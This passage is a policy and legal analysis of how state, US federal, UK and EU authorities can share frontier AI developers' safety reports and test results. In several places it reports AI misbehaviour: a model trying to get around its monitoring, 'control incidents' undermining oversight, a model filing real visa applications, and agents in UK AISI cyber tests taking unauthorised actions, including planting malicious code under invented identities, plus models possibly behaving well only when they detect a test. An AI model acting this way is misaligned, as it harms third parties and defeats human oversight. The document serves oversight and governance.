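The wording of New York's clause supports sending the summary to Brussels, although nobody has tested it in court. The clause refers to "other governmental entities", which is a strange way to describe New York agencies alone. It also exempts from the state's public records law any reports that the office passes on. That exemption is of little use to a foreign recipient, which suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of New York bodies, but the same argument would also exclude Cal OES and CAISI. A standing agreement with the AI Office would need more care than a single transfer, because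 the US Constitution restricts the agreements that states can make with foreign powers without Congress's consent.

CAISI should therefore ask New York for the summary. This would not evade California's law, because the DFS office received its copy under New York's law. Cal OES could even suggest the transfer, if it revealed nothing found only in its own files.

New York has reason to send California a document that Cal OES already has, because officials do not know in advance that the two versions match. If the company described the monitoring failures to one state but not the other, both offices would want to know why, since both laws prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The versions could also differ for innocent reasons if the company filed them on different dates. The DFS office could prevent such differences by agreeing only to a schedule that matches California's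 dates.

Once California receives the New York copy, the state's need-to-know limit should apply, because it covers "any reports related to internal use". California's public records exemption is less certain to apply, because it refers to summaries filed under California law.

A company may write less in its New York summary if it knows the summary could be shared with Washington or Brussels. Neither law prescribes what a summary must contain, so the state with the most freedom to share summaries could receive the least informative ones. New York is better placed than California to prevent this, because S. 8828 authorizes the DFS office to consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could use this power to set minimum contents for summaries. The same provision mentions "sharing plans and protocols", but the surrounding text concerns what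 developers must report or publish, so it is unclear whether the phrase was meant to cover sharing between governments.

### What can travel in an incident report

Even if Cal OES cannot send CAISI the summary, it may be able to share some information about the model through incident reports. It is allowed to send these reports to the federal government, and each one states whether the incident involved internal use.

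In the example, the model's attempts to get around monitoring might count as a critical safety incident under New York's law. The law lists four kinds of incident, and three require actual harm. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company that has just concluded that the risk is low will probably say the last condition is not met.

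If the company does file a report, CAISI would not necessarily learn from the short state form how many employees use the model, what else the model does or how the monitoring works. Companies may file amended reports as they find out more, and Cal OES may send those on too. Cal OES should not fill the gaps by copying details from the summary into a covering letter, because on the restrictive reading that would be sharing the summary in another form.

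California's need-to-know limit covers "any" report related to internal use, so it might also apply to an incident report that involves such use. Cal OES would be wise to send such a report to named people at CAISI and record why each of them needs it.

Most of what a company does with an unreleased model will never appear in an incident report, because nothing serious enough to qualify will have gone wrong. The summaries also cover ordinary use, which an authority needs to know about if it wants to spot a problem before it leads to an incident.

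### When developers report to Washington instead

So far the reports have started in the states, but they could later start with the federal government and pass to the states. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes how all three laws let developers meet certain state duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard. The state must first designate the standard, which can be a federal law, regulation or guidance document, so a state would not necessarily have to wait for Congress.

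California's version could leave Cal OES without incident reports. A developer that declares that it intends to follow a designated federal standard complies with California's reporting rules by meeting that standard. The standard does not have to require any report to California, so Cal OES would then have to ask a federal agency for information that companies now send it directly. Illinois has the same weakness, although it will accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits.

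New York avoided the problem with one extra sentence, which requires developers that use the federal option to send the DFS office a copy of each incident report when they send it to federal authorities. California and Illinois could adopt this rule with little extra work for companies, which would already have written the report.

Federal rules are less likely to replace the internal-use summaries in California and New York than in Illinois. California's federal option applies to the section on incident reporting, and the duty to file summaries is in a separate section, 22757.12(d), quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York also limits its option to incident reports. Illinois's option applies to the whole Act, to the extent that a company meets the federal standard, so a federal rule on internal use could replace the Illinois summaries too.

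If the federal option comes into use, New York could have the most complete files of the three states, because it would still receive both kinds of document. It would also have the broadest power to share them.

### Transfers so far

No transfer under any of these clauses is publicly known, and so far only California is collecting reports.

California may have shared reports without any public sign of it. The reports are exempt from public disclosure, and section 22757.13 does not require Cal OES to tell the developer or the public when it shares one. From 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymized information about incidents, but it does not have to say how many reports it shared or with whom. Legislators could ask for those numbers without exposing any company's secrets.

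Cal OES has worked with other states on cybersecurity. The web page that links to its AI reporting portal also describes the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which state and local governments exchange information about cyberthreats. A separate California statute, also on CounselStack, gives the state's cybersecurity center until 1 January 2027 to prepare for closer collaboration on AI cybersecurity. These arrangements could help Cal OES send a warning quickly and securely, but they do not give it permission to send a summary.

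### A shared platform for the states

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing the reports through a platform that financial regulators already have. Narayan is concerned that serious risks can appear before a model reaches the public, since companies often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Narayan cites the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test in which OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

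New York is a natural place to start because it put its AI office inside a financial regulator. State financial regulators have already built systems to share sensitive information about companies that operate across the country, and they use them.

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, an association of state regulators, runs two systems that show how this could work. A mortgage lender or money transmitter enters its records once in the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS), and regulators in each state where it wants a license can examine them. Examiners use the State Examination System to request documents from a company, and regulators from several states can work on the same inspection. A similar system for AI reports might let the DFS office upload a summary, choose which agencies can open it and record who does.

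NMLS also has unusually strong legal protection. Under the federal SAFE Act of 2008, confidentiality rules and legal privileges continue to apply to information after it enters the system. State and federal officials who oversee mortgages or financial services can receive the information without ending those protections. The Act also shields protected information from federal and state public records laws, which New York's own exemption cannot do. The SAFE Act does not name the State Examination System, so the protection of information there depends more on state laws and agreements between regulators.

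This protection may not extend to AI reports. The SAFE Act refers to "any information or material" provided to NMLS, which is broad enough to include an internal-use summary. But Congress wrote the law to license people who arrange mortgages, and a court might hesitate to apply it to a document about an unreleased AI model. The Act also protects sharing with officials who oversee financial services, but Cal OES and its Illinois counterpart manage emergencies, and CAISI sets no rules for banks, so the people who most need the summaries may fall outside the protection.

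In most other states, the regulator with access would be a banking department that has no responsibility for frontier AI. It could give a summary to the state's emergency or cybersecurity officials, but the federal protection might not extend to that onward sharing.

Other states also could not contribute as much as New York. On the restrictive reading, California is not allowed to upload its internal-use summaries, and Illinois's law has the same gap. Most states do not collect such summaries. At first the platform would mainly distribute New York's documents. That would still be useful, but companies might object that dozens of new offices could read their secrets when few had the power to act on them.

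A single collection of summaries from every large developer would also be a security risk, because it would be a tempting target for spies and thieves. New York's law requires the DFS office to take reasonable precautions to limit access to authorized personnel, so the office could not give every regulator on the platform access to everything.

Narayan's title is right about New York's side of the plan, because from 1 January 2027 the DFS office will have the power to send summaries to other states without any new law. Those states' own laws determine whether they can protect what they receive or send anything back, and some of those laws will need changes. The office could begin with separate agreements with Cal OES and the Illinois agency, which already have to restrict access to reports of this kind, and postpone a national platform until more states have someone assigned to read the summaries.

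## Sharing inside the US federal government

No federal law clearly requires AI companies to report when a model escapes their control (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). Federal agencies therefore depend mainly on what companies volunteer and on any incident reports that states send them. An agency can usually share this material with another federal agency for official work if its agreement with the company allows that. It has much less freedom to share the material with a state or foreign authority, and even less if the material is classified.

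### What CAISI holds

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. These cover evaluations before release, assessments after release and related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

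CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models that companies never released. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* cites NIST's announcement for that figure and adds that companies often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI may therefore have its own measurements of a model that Cal OES knows only from the company's summary.

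The parties have not published the confidentiality terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI may give results to other agencies, whether a company can object, or whether a regulator could use the results against the company that supplied the model. A Commerce spokesperson called the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements "MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), a term used for both binding contracts and statements of intent. NIST also does joint work under cooperative research and development agreements, and a federal statute forbids agencies from disclosing a partner's trade secrets obtained under them. An official who wants to share a CAISI result should first find out which kind of agreement applies.

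In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor formed a task force called TRAINS to coordinate testing for national security risks, with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. But helping CAISI run a test does not give a government biologist the right to take the results back to their own agency.

### The Trade Secrets Act

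The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose certain business information "to any extent not authorized by law". The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the official must lose their job. The Act covers what officials learn through their work about a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or "style of work". It would almost certainly cover a description of how a company uses an unreleased model, even if the description contained no technical secret.

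The meaning of "authorized by law" comes mainly from *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown*, a 1979 Supreme Court case. Chrysler had sued to stop a defense agency from releasing Chrysler's reports on hiring minorities and women. The Court held that an agency's regulation can authorize disclosure only if it affects people's rights, rests on a power that Congress granted, and went through the required procedure. The government defended its disclosure rules under a general power to manage records and an executive order on equal employment, but the Court found that the rules failed this test because no statute behind them gave a power to disclose.

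A White House instruction to release a company's test results would probably fail for the same reason, unless a statute supported it. The Freedom of Information Act does not help much either, because it exempts confidential commercial information from the duty to publish. The usual solution is a waiver from the company, because its consent normally removes the confidentiality that the Trade Secrets Act protects.

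Companies cannot sue under the Act itself, but *Chrysler* lets them challenge a planned disclosure under the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency should therefore normally tell the company before it releases anything outside the government.

### Does a transfer to another agency count as disclosure?

The Act contains no exception for sharing with other agencies, and it covers making information known "in any manner". Taken literally, that could include an email from CAISI to the NSA. But it could equally include a conversation between two CAISI employees, which Congress can hardly have meant to criminalize. Other statutes support both readings. The Privacy Act restricts disclosure "to any person, or to another agency", which suggests that Congress mentions agencies when it wants to cover them. The Paperwork Reduction Act, however, uses the word "disclosure" for a transfer between agencies.

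Officials can probably share the information with another agency that needs it for its lawful work, subject to any stricter statute and the terms on which the company supplied it. A cautious official would still look for specific legal authority to share it, and several statutes may apply.

| Statute | Information covered | Effect on a transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork Reduction Act, 44 U.S.C. 3510 | Answers to identical questions put to ten or more people or companies | Permitted if consistent with other law; the recipient's staff take on the sender's confidentiality duties and penalties |
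| Law on cooperative research agreements, 15 U.S.C. 3710a | Trade secrets from a research partner | Bars disclosure, with no express exception for other agencies |
| Cyber incident reporting law, 6 U.S.C. 681g | Reports of cyber incidents from the organization affected | Agency must send them to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 24 hours, once CISA's final rule takes effect |
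| Federal Trade Commission Act, 15 U.S.C. 57b-2 | Documents the Commission obtains in investigations | Other law enforcement agencies may receive them after promising confidentiality and limited use |
| Privacy Act, 5 U.S.C. 552a | Agency records about identifiable people | Needs the person's consent or a listed exception |

The Paperwork Reduction Act probably does not cover CAISI's tests, although it seems the obvious route for sharing reports. CAISI has announced agreements with five developers, and it does not simply ask them identical questions. The Act would more likely cover a standard incident form for the whole industry, because the regulations presume that a request to most of an industry meets the threshold of ten respondents, even when the industry has fewer companies.

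### The June order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave much of the responsibility for frontier model testing to the security agencies. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

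Commerce had been doing this kind of testing, but its only required role is to be consulted, through NIST's director. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that the drafters added the Commerce Secretary to the consultation chain only after a May draft.

Under the framework, a developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order makes this access subject to appropriate confidentiality, use and nondisclosure requirements but does not specify them. If those requirements name only the NSA as a recipient, CAISI will need the developer's consent to see what the NSA has learned.

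The order directs the lead agencies to share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention sharing them with states or foreign governments. Elsewhere, it mentions state and local authorities as recipients of cybersecurity tools.

This framework is poorly suited to models that stay inside the company. Developers may ask whether a model under development is covered, but the 30-day access period is counted back from a planned release. Without a planned release, the period has no starting point, and the company can use the model internally for months without offering access.

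About a week after the order, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this from the Wall Street Journal, which relied on unnamed sources. Those sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. The pause therefore mattered less to the NSA than to Cal OES or a foreign regulator, which need no legal gateway to read a published assessment. Some officials also complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, which could leave different agencies with separate results on the same model.

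### The unpublished August framework

On 4 August the White House met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia to review the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), companies had commented on a draft, but the White House did not let attendees scan or photograph the final copy, so they had to rely on memory.

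The framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly. Sources also told Axios that it left open who in government reviews or has access to the models, and how to define a covered model. An official would need answers to these questions before forwarding a result.

The framework may be classified or just unpublished. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, calls the review process classified, but Forlini found it unclear whether national security was the reason for the secrecy. The June order requires a classified benchmark but does not require the framework itself to be classified, so it's possible that only some parts are. Semafor offered a more benign explanation, that the government had not yet developed enough of a process to keep secret. The White House could show an unpublished procedure to Cal OES immediately, but a classified one would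 require cleared readers.

### How classification changes who can read a report

Executive Order 13526, the President's standing order on classified information, sets two main conditions for classification. The government must own, produce or control the information, and an authorized official must judge that its disclosure could damage national security. A company's internal-use summary does not become classified just because its contents are alarming. A model's score on the NSA's classified benchmark may well be classified, and if so, an analyst who copies it into another report must carry over the classification. But under the Atomic Energy Act, some nuclear weapons information can be secret from the moment anyone creates it.

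To read a classified report, an official needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Sharing can then become easier. An agency that has received a classified document may generally pass it to another agency without asking the agency that wrote it, unless that agency has marked the document as requiring permission. Staff at the NSA, CISA and CAISI can then discuss the same results on secure networks. Companies may also be willing to provide details they would not put in an ordinary email. But the Trade Secrets Act and the company's agreement still apply to any business information in the file.

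Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased model and finds that it can break into well-defended networks. The table shows what other authorities would need in order to receive the results.

| Who asks | If the results are unclassified | If the results are classified |
|---|---|---|
| NSA or CISA | An official need, and terms that allow the transfer | The same, plus clearances |
| Federal Trade Commission | The same, but a limit on use may rule out enforcement | The same, plus clearances; hard to use in open court |
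| Cal OES or the DFS office | Legal authority or a waiver | The same, plus clearances, a federal sponsor and secure storage |
| A foreign authority | Legal authority or a waiver, usually with a confidentiality arrangement | The same, plus a US decision to release classified information to that government |

Executive Order 13526 lists state governments, and specifically their emergency management bodies, among those that may receive classified information. A 2010 order normally limits their staff to the Secret level, so a Top Secret finding would need special approval. Even a cleared official at California's Office of Emergency Services could not put a classified finding in an ordinary case file or discuss it with an uncleared lawyer.

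In an emergency, an agency head may authorize disclosing classified information to people without clearances when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life. This would allow an agency to warn California about an attack in progress, but not to send it test results every quarter.

### The October reporting process

The next change concerned how developers report incidents. Between May and August 2026, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice government form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the incident prompted the first action by the White House's new AI task force. The task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately.

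The task force is called the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's preferred term for AI since an executive order in September. Adopting its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends in mid-February 2027. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War (the Defense Department's secondary name), is responsible for designing a process for companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the process as an early warning system for breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

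The task force has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot create an exception to the Trade Secrets Act, and companies have no legal duty to meet its demand for immediate disclosure. They may still feel they have little choice, because Michael has threatened to use export controls against those that do not cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). The threat is credible because the government used export controls in June to take two Anthropic models off the market until the company strengthened their security.

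A day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the practices create channels for sharing reports with the three agencies. They cover "control incidents" and near misses. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that undermine its operator's restrictions or human oversight.

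These practices go further than the state laws on internal use, because they cover control incidents even if nobody outside the company is affected. An unreleased model that disabled its monitoring and did no other damage could appear in a federal report, while California might receive no incident report. But reporting is voluntary, and a company that reports to one of the agencies cannot assume that the other two will find out. The safest course is to send the report to all three and say in it that they may share it with each other.

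Michael's process could reach more officials with different jobs. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that one of the task force's leaders is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. A company might be less candid about its mistakes if its report could reach a body that might sue it. Hoefer makes a similar point about how useful candid reports are to plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors.

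In November the task force reportedly urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage reporting. The source, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, is a software company's news page that gives inconsistent dates for the meeting, so companies should not rely on it. Even if the account is accurate, such advice would not bind state attorneys general or stop private lawsuits. A written rule that agencies may use incident reports only for safety work would reassure companies more, and Michael could include one in the filing terms.

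### What the federal bills could change

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI are before Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law, so officials cannot use them to justify sharing a report. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

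A regulator would change how federal confidentiality works. The MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The regulator could then demand evidence that CAISI now has to negotiate for, and a company could not withdraw because it disliked how the government shared its results. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. They would learn a great deal that never appears in a report, so rules that apply only to documents would not cover much of what they know.

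A separate bill from Senator Mark Warner, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, deals more directly with how the government tracks and processes AI incidents. Whichever proposal advances, its sharing clause should expressly cover reports on internal use, to avoid the doubt California's law has created about its summaries. The clause should also name state offices as permitted recipients, because companies would also continue to file reports with them under the three major bills.

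## Sharing between the US and UK AI institutes

The UK's AISI is the foreign body best placed to learn what CAISI knows. In April 2024 the two governments agreed that their institutes would share information, and later that year the institutes tested unreleased models together. But the agreement gives neither institute a right to the other's results, and national law and the institutes' contracts with developers still apply to every transfer. AISI also relies on developers to give it access to models voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two developers to withhold new models from AISI until the US had reviewed them, and AISI had no legal power to demand access.

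### The 2024 memorandum

The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, collaborate on research and explore exchanging staff. They also intend to share information across all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

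This is broad enough to cover a developer's report on internal use as well as the institutes' own test results. But "intend" creates no duty to share, and the reference to contracts means that promises to developers take priority, so the memorandum does not release AISI from any agreement to keep a company's results to itself.

The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* was more enthusiastic, stating that the countries would share "vital information about the capabilities and risks" of AI models. Neither document specifies who inside each government may read this information or whether the recipient may pass it on, so an official who sends a file under the memorandum has to settle those points separately.

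### What the institutes shared in 2024

The first publicly known transfer went from AISI, the UK institute, to its US counterpart. AISI tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes Anthropic's statement that AISI then shared its results with the US institute. The US institute received them before it had a formal agreement to test Anthropic's models, which it signed in August. Anthropic disclosed the transfer and evidently had no serious objection, but this does not show that AISI needed its consent.

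Later that year the institutes jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October and OpenAI's o1 in December. This involved less sharing than "jointly" may suggest. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests", and each institute had its own access to the model, so neither had to obtain it from the other. In their technical report on the Claude test, the institutes explain that they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial findings before each model's release.

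Their cybersecurity results show why a second set of findings is useful.

| Model tested | US result on 40 public challenges | UK result on "apprentice" level challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5%, against 35% for the best comparison model | 36%, against 29% for the best comparison model |
| o1 | 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model | 46%, the same as the best comparison model |

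An official who saw only the US results would have thought the new Claude was slightly worse at hacking than an existing model, but the UK results suggested it was better. The US institute found a clear lead for o1, while the UK institute, AISI, found none. On AISI's easier challenges, o1 scored 79%, against 90% for the best comparison model. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since NIST warns that small differences can fall within the margin of error. The version of o1 they tested also had trouble using software tools, and each institute adapted its own test programs to compensate. The institutes could look for such explanations because they were discussing the results with each other.

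AISI did not publish its biology findings on either model, though the US institute may have seen them in private. AISI also developed 32 of its 47 cyber challenges privately, along with some of the jailbreaks it used on Claude, whereas the US institute relied mainly on public benchmarks. Keeping challenges secret makes sense because a model that has seen one during training can get a high score without having the skill. An institute can share a score without sharing the challenge, but the recipient will find it harder to judge what the score means.

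Material that reaches one institute can also go to other agencies. According to the o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), experts from CISA and the NSA reviewed transcripts of the US cyber tests. A developer that agrees to an exchange between the two institutes should therefore ask which other agencies will take part.

A third exercise avoided most of these difficulties because it used a model that anyone could download, which left the institutes few developer secrets to protect. In October and November 2024, the two institutes and their counterpart in Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B. NIST reports that their experts met weekly, and that the aim was to learn how to run a joint test rather than to discover anything new about the model.

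The developers of Claude and o1 consented to the testing, but whether they also had to approve what the institutes told each other depends on confidentiality terms that are not public. Those terms may differ between the institutes, since Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* refers to its "respective agreements" with them. An official at either institute should start with that institute's own agreement and, if it does not clearly permit the transfer, ask the developer for a waiver. The official needs this permission even if the other institute has tested the same model, because the developer may have given that institute a different version or less information.

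### AISI's position in UK law

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no founding statute and cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or a document. Leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

AISI can usually send a document to another government unless something forbids it. It is part of a UK department headed by a minister, and such departments have general powers under the common law. Officials at the EU's AI Office and Cal OES, by contrast, look for a provision that permits a transfer.

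The most likely obstacle to the UK's AISI sharing a report is its contract with the developer. Even if the contract doesn't address sharing, English law protects information that a company supplies in confidence, and regulations from 2018 add remedies for the misuse of trade secrets. The courts can excuse a disclosure that serves the public interest. This might cover an urgent warning about a dangerous model, but AISI would be unwise to rely on it for routine transfers of test results.

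Section 19 of the UK's Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 allows anyone to give information to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ to help the service carry out its functions, without breaching a duty of confidence. It does not cover disclosures to CAISI. If AISI found that an unreleased model could break into well-defended networks, and its contract did not allow it to tell anyone else, it could still tell GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. GCHQ could then pass the information to the NSA if this was necessary for GCHQ's own work. CAISI might learn of the finding only if the NSA chose to share it. By telling GCHQ, AISI would also risk losing the developer's cooperation.

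UK law protects documents sent from the US to the UK fairly well. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a UK official who received a confidential document from the US government could commit a crime by disclosing it without authority if the disclosure is damaging. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts confidential information obtained from another state, although officials must weigh the public interest in releasing it.

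That Act protects AISI's own test results less clearly. Its exemption for information supplied in confidence covers only what a public authority obtained from someone else, so it would normally cover a developer's report but not a score that AISI measured itself, unless the score revealed something the developer had supplied. AISI may have to rely on the exemptions for commercial interests or national security to withhold its own results.

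### What a British AI bill could change

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, proposed a bill that would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers. Parliament has not passed such a bill.

Binding agreements would make AISI less dependent on developers' goodwill, but a US company could still face a British demand for a model that US export controls forbade it to send.

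Making AISI independent could make sharing harder. A statutory body has only the powers its statute gives it, expressly or by implication, so AISI could lose the general powers it has as part of a department. A bill that gave AISI a new legal status should therefore include a gateway for sharing both developers' reports and AISI's own findings with foreign AI institutes.

*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the government is also planning a narrower measure. It would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to tighten critical infrastructure operators' duties to report AI-related security breaches. Those reports would come from organisations such as power companies after breaches of their own systems, so AISI would learn little from them about how a developer uses an unreleased model.

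### The White House request

For several months before the September request, the US government had been influencing who could use new models. In June it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market temporarily. The same month, the Office of the National Cyber Director and another White House office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. The White House called such cooperation voluntary, but *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models.

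Anthropic had a separate reason to be careful about outside testing. On 4 August AISI published a report on cyber tests in which AI agents had acted against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access for the tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* counts 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected the code. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring.

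In early September Anthropic withheld its next model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time the company had excluded AISI from its pre-release evaluations. Anthropic announced that it was limiting the model to a set of US organisations and working with the US government to extend access to international partners. This suggests that the US government's wishes mattered more than the August incident, although both may have played a part.

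On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

The White House gave its reasons only through unnamed sources. According to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle, it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, a short delay could give US organisations time to fix their systems. That would justify testing in the US first, but not keeping the model from AISI indefinitely.

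A senior official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's record of testing Anthropic's models before release. If such a policy existed, it was probably only a few months old.

Anthropic appears to have complied. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, describes the September launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. OpenAI's response is less clear because it would not comment. Butcher calls the White House's message an order, but Politico described it as a request, and such a request is not legally binding. The companies still had good reason to take it seriously after the export controls in June.

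### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give AISI early access to their models without defying the White House, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

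Butcher attributes the reversal to private lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. That doesn't explain why the US agreed. It may have finished securing its systems, or it may have decided that the request was doing too much damage to relations with an ally. Butcher also lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models AISI could test again. The September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the request may have covered more companies than they suggested.

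Since then, Anthropic has published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which appeared on 23 October alongside an independent report from AISI on the same incident. Anthropic examined the nine test runs, out of 43, in which Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The two reports show that cooperation continued, but because they concern a model that AISI had tested months earlier, they do not establish that AISI has since received new models before their release.

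Both the request and its reversal were informal, so the White House could make the same request again for the next model. AISI should therefore try to get the information it most needs from a developer early, and agree with the developer at that point whether it may keep and share its results if its access to the model ends.

### Models, reports and findings

The September request was about access to models. AISI can also learn about a model from the developer's reports or another government's findings, but whether it receives those depends on separate decisions.

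| What AISI wants | Who can provide it | What AISI can do with it | Effect of the September request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer, if US export controls allow | Run its own tests | Access delayed until after US review |
| The developer's report | The developer, or an authority that holds a copy and may share it | Study the company's evidence, usually without being able to check it | None reported |
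| CAISI's findings | CAISI, if its agreement and US secrecy law allow | Compare them with the developer's claims and its own results | None reported |

Mythos 5.1 shows the difference between having a model and having a report on it. While Anthropic was keeping the model from AISI, AISI could still read Anthropic's own assessment. In that assessment's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for its predecessor, according to eWeek. But without the model, AISI could not run different simulations or test whether Mythos 5.1 behaved better only because it recognised that it was in a test.

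AISI could have asked Anthropic for the full evidence behind the figures, because the White House had reportedly asked only for models to be withheld. Anthropic might have refused, but a document would not have given AISI the hacking abilities that concerned the White House. From January 2027, AISI will also be able to ask New York's DFS office for internal-use summaries, since AISI is part of a national government department and should therefore count as a governmental entity under New York's law.

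CAISI's findings would have been AISI's best substitute for access to the model, since CAISI is independent of the developer. But AISI could no longer count on CAISI publishing them. Gizmodo names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, among the officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing its reports on models. Three months later, Cairncross's office made the request to withhold models from AISI. A US review would do less harm to AISI's work if the White House let CAISI send AISI the results as soon as they were ready. The memorandum already provides a basis for that, if the developer's agreement and US secrecy law permit the transfer.

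The October reversal gave AISI back the chance to test models, but it did not entitle AISI to the developers' reports or to CAISI's results. CAISI likewise may have tested a model thoroughly without seeing what AISI found in it.

### Models that will never be released

UK AISI says it tests AI systems before and after deployment. It concentrates on systems likely to match or surpass the most capable ones available. A model used only inside a company could easily meet that standard, but without a planned release, nothing prompts the company to offer it for testing.

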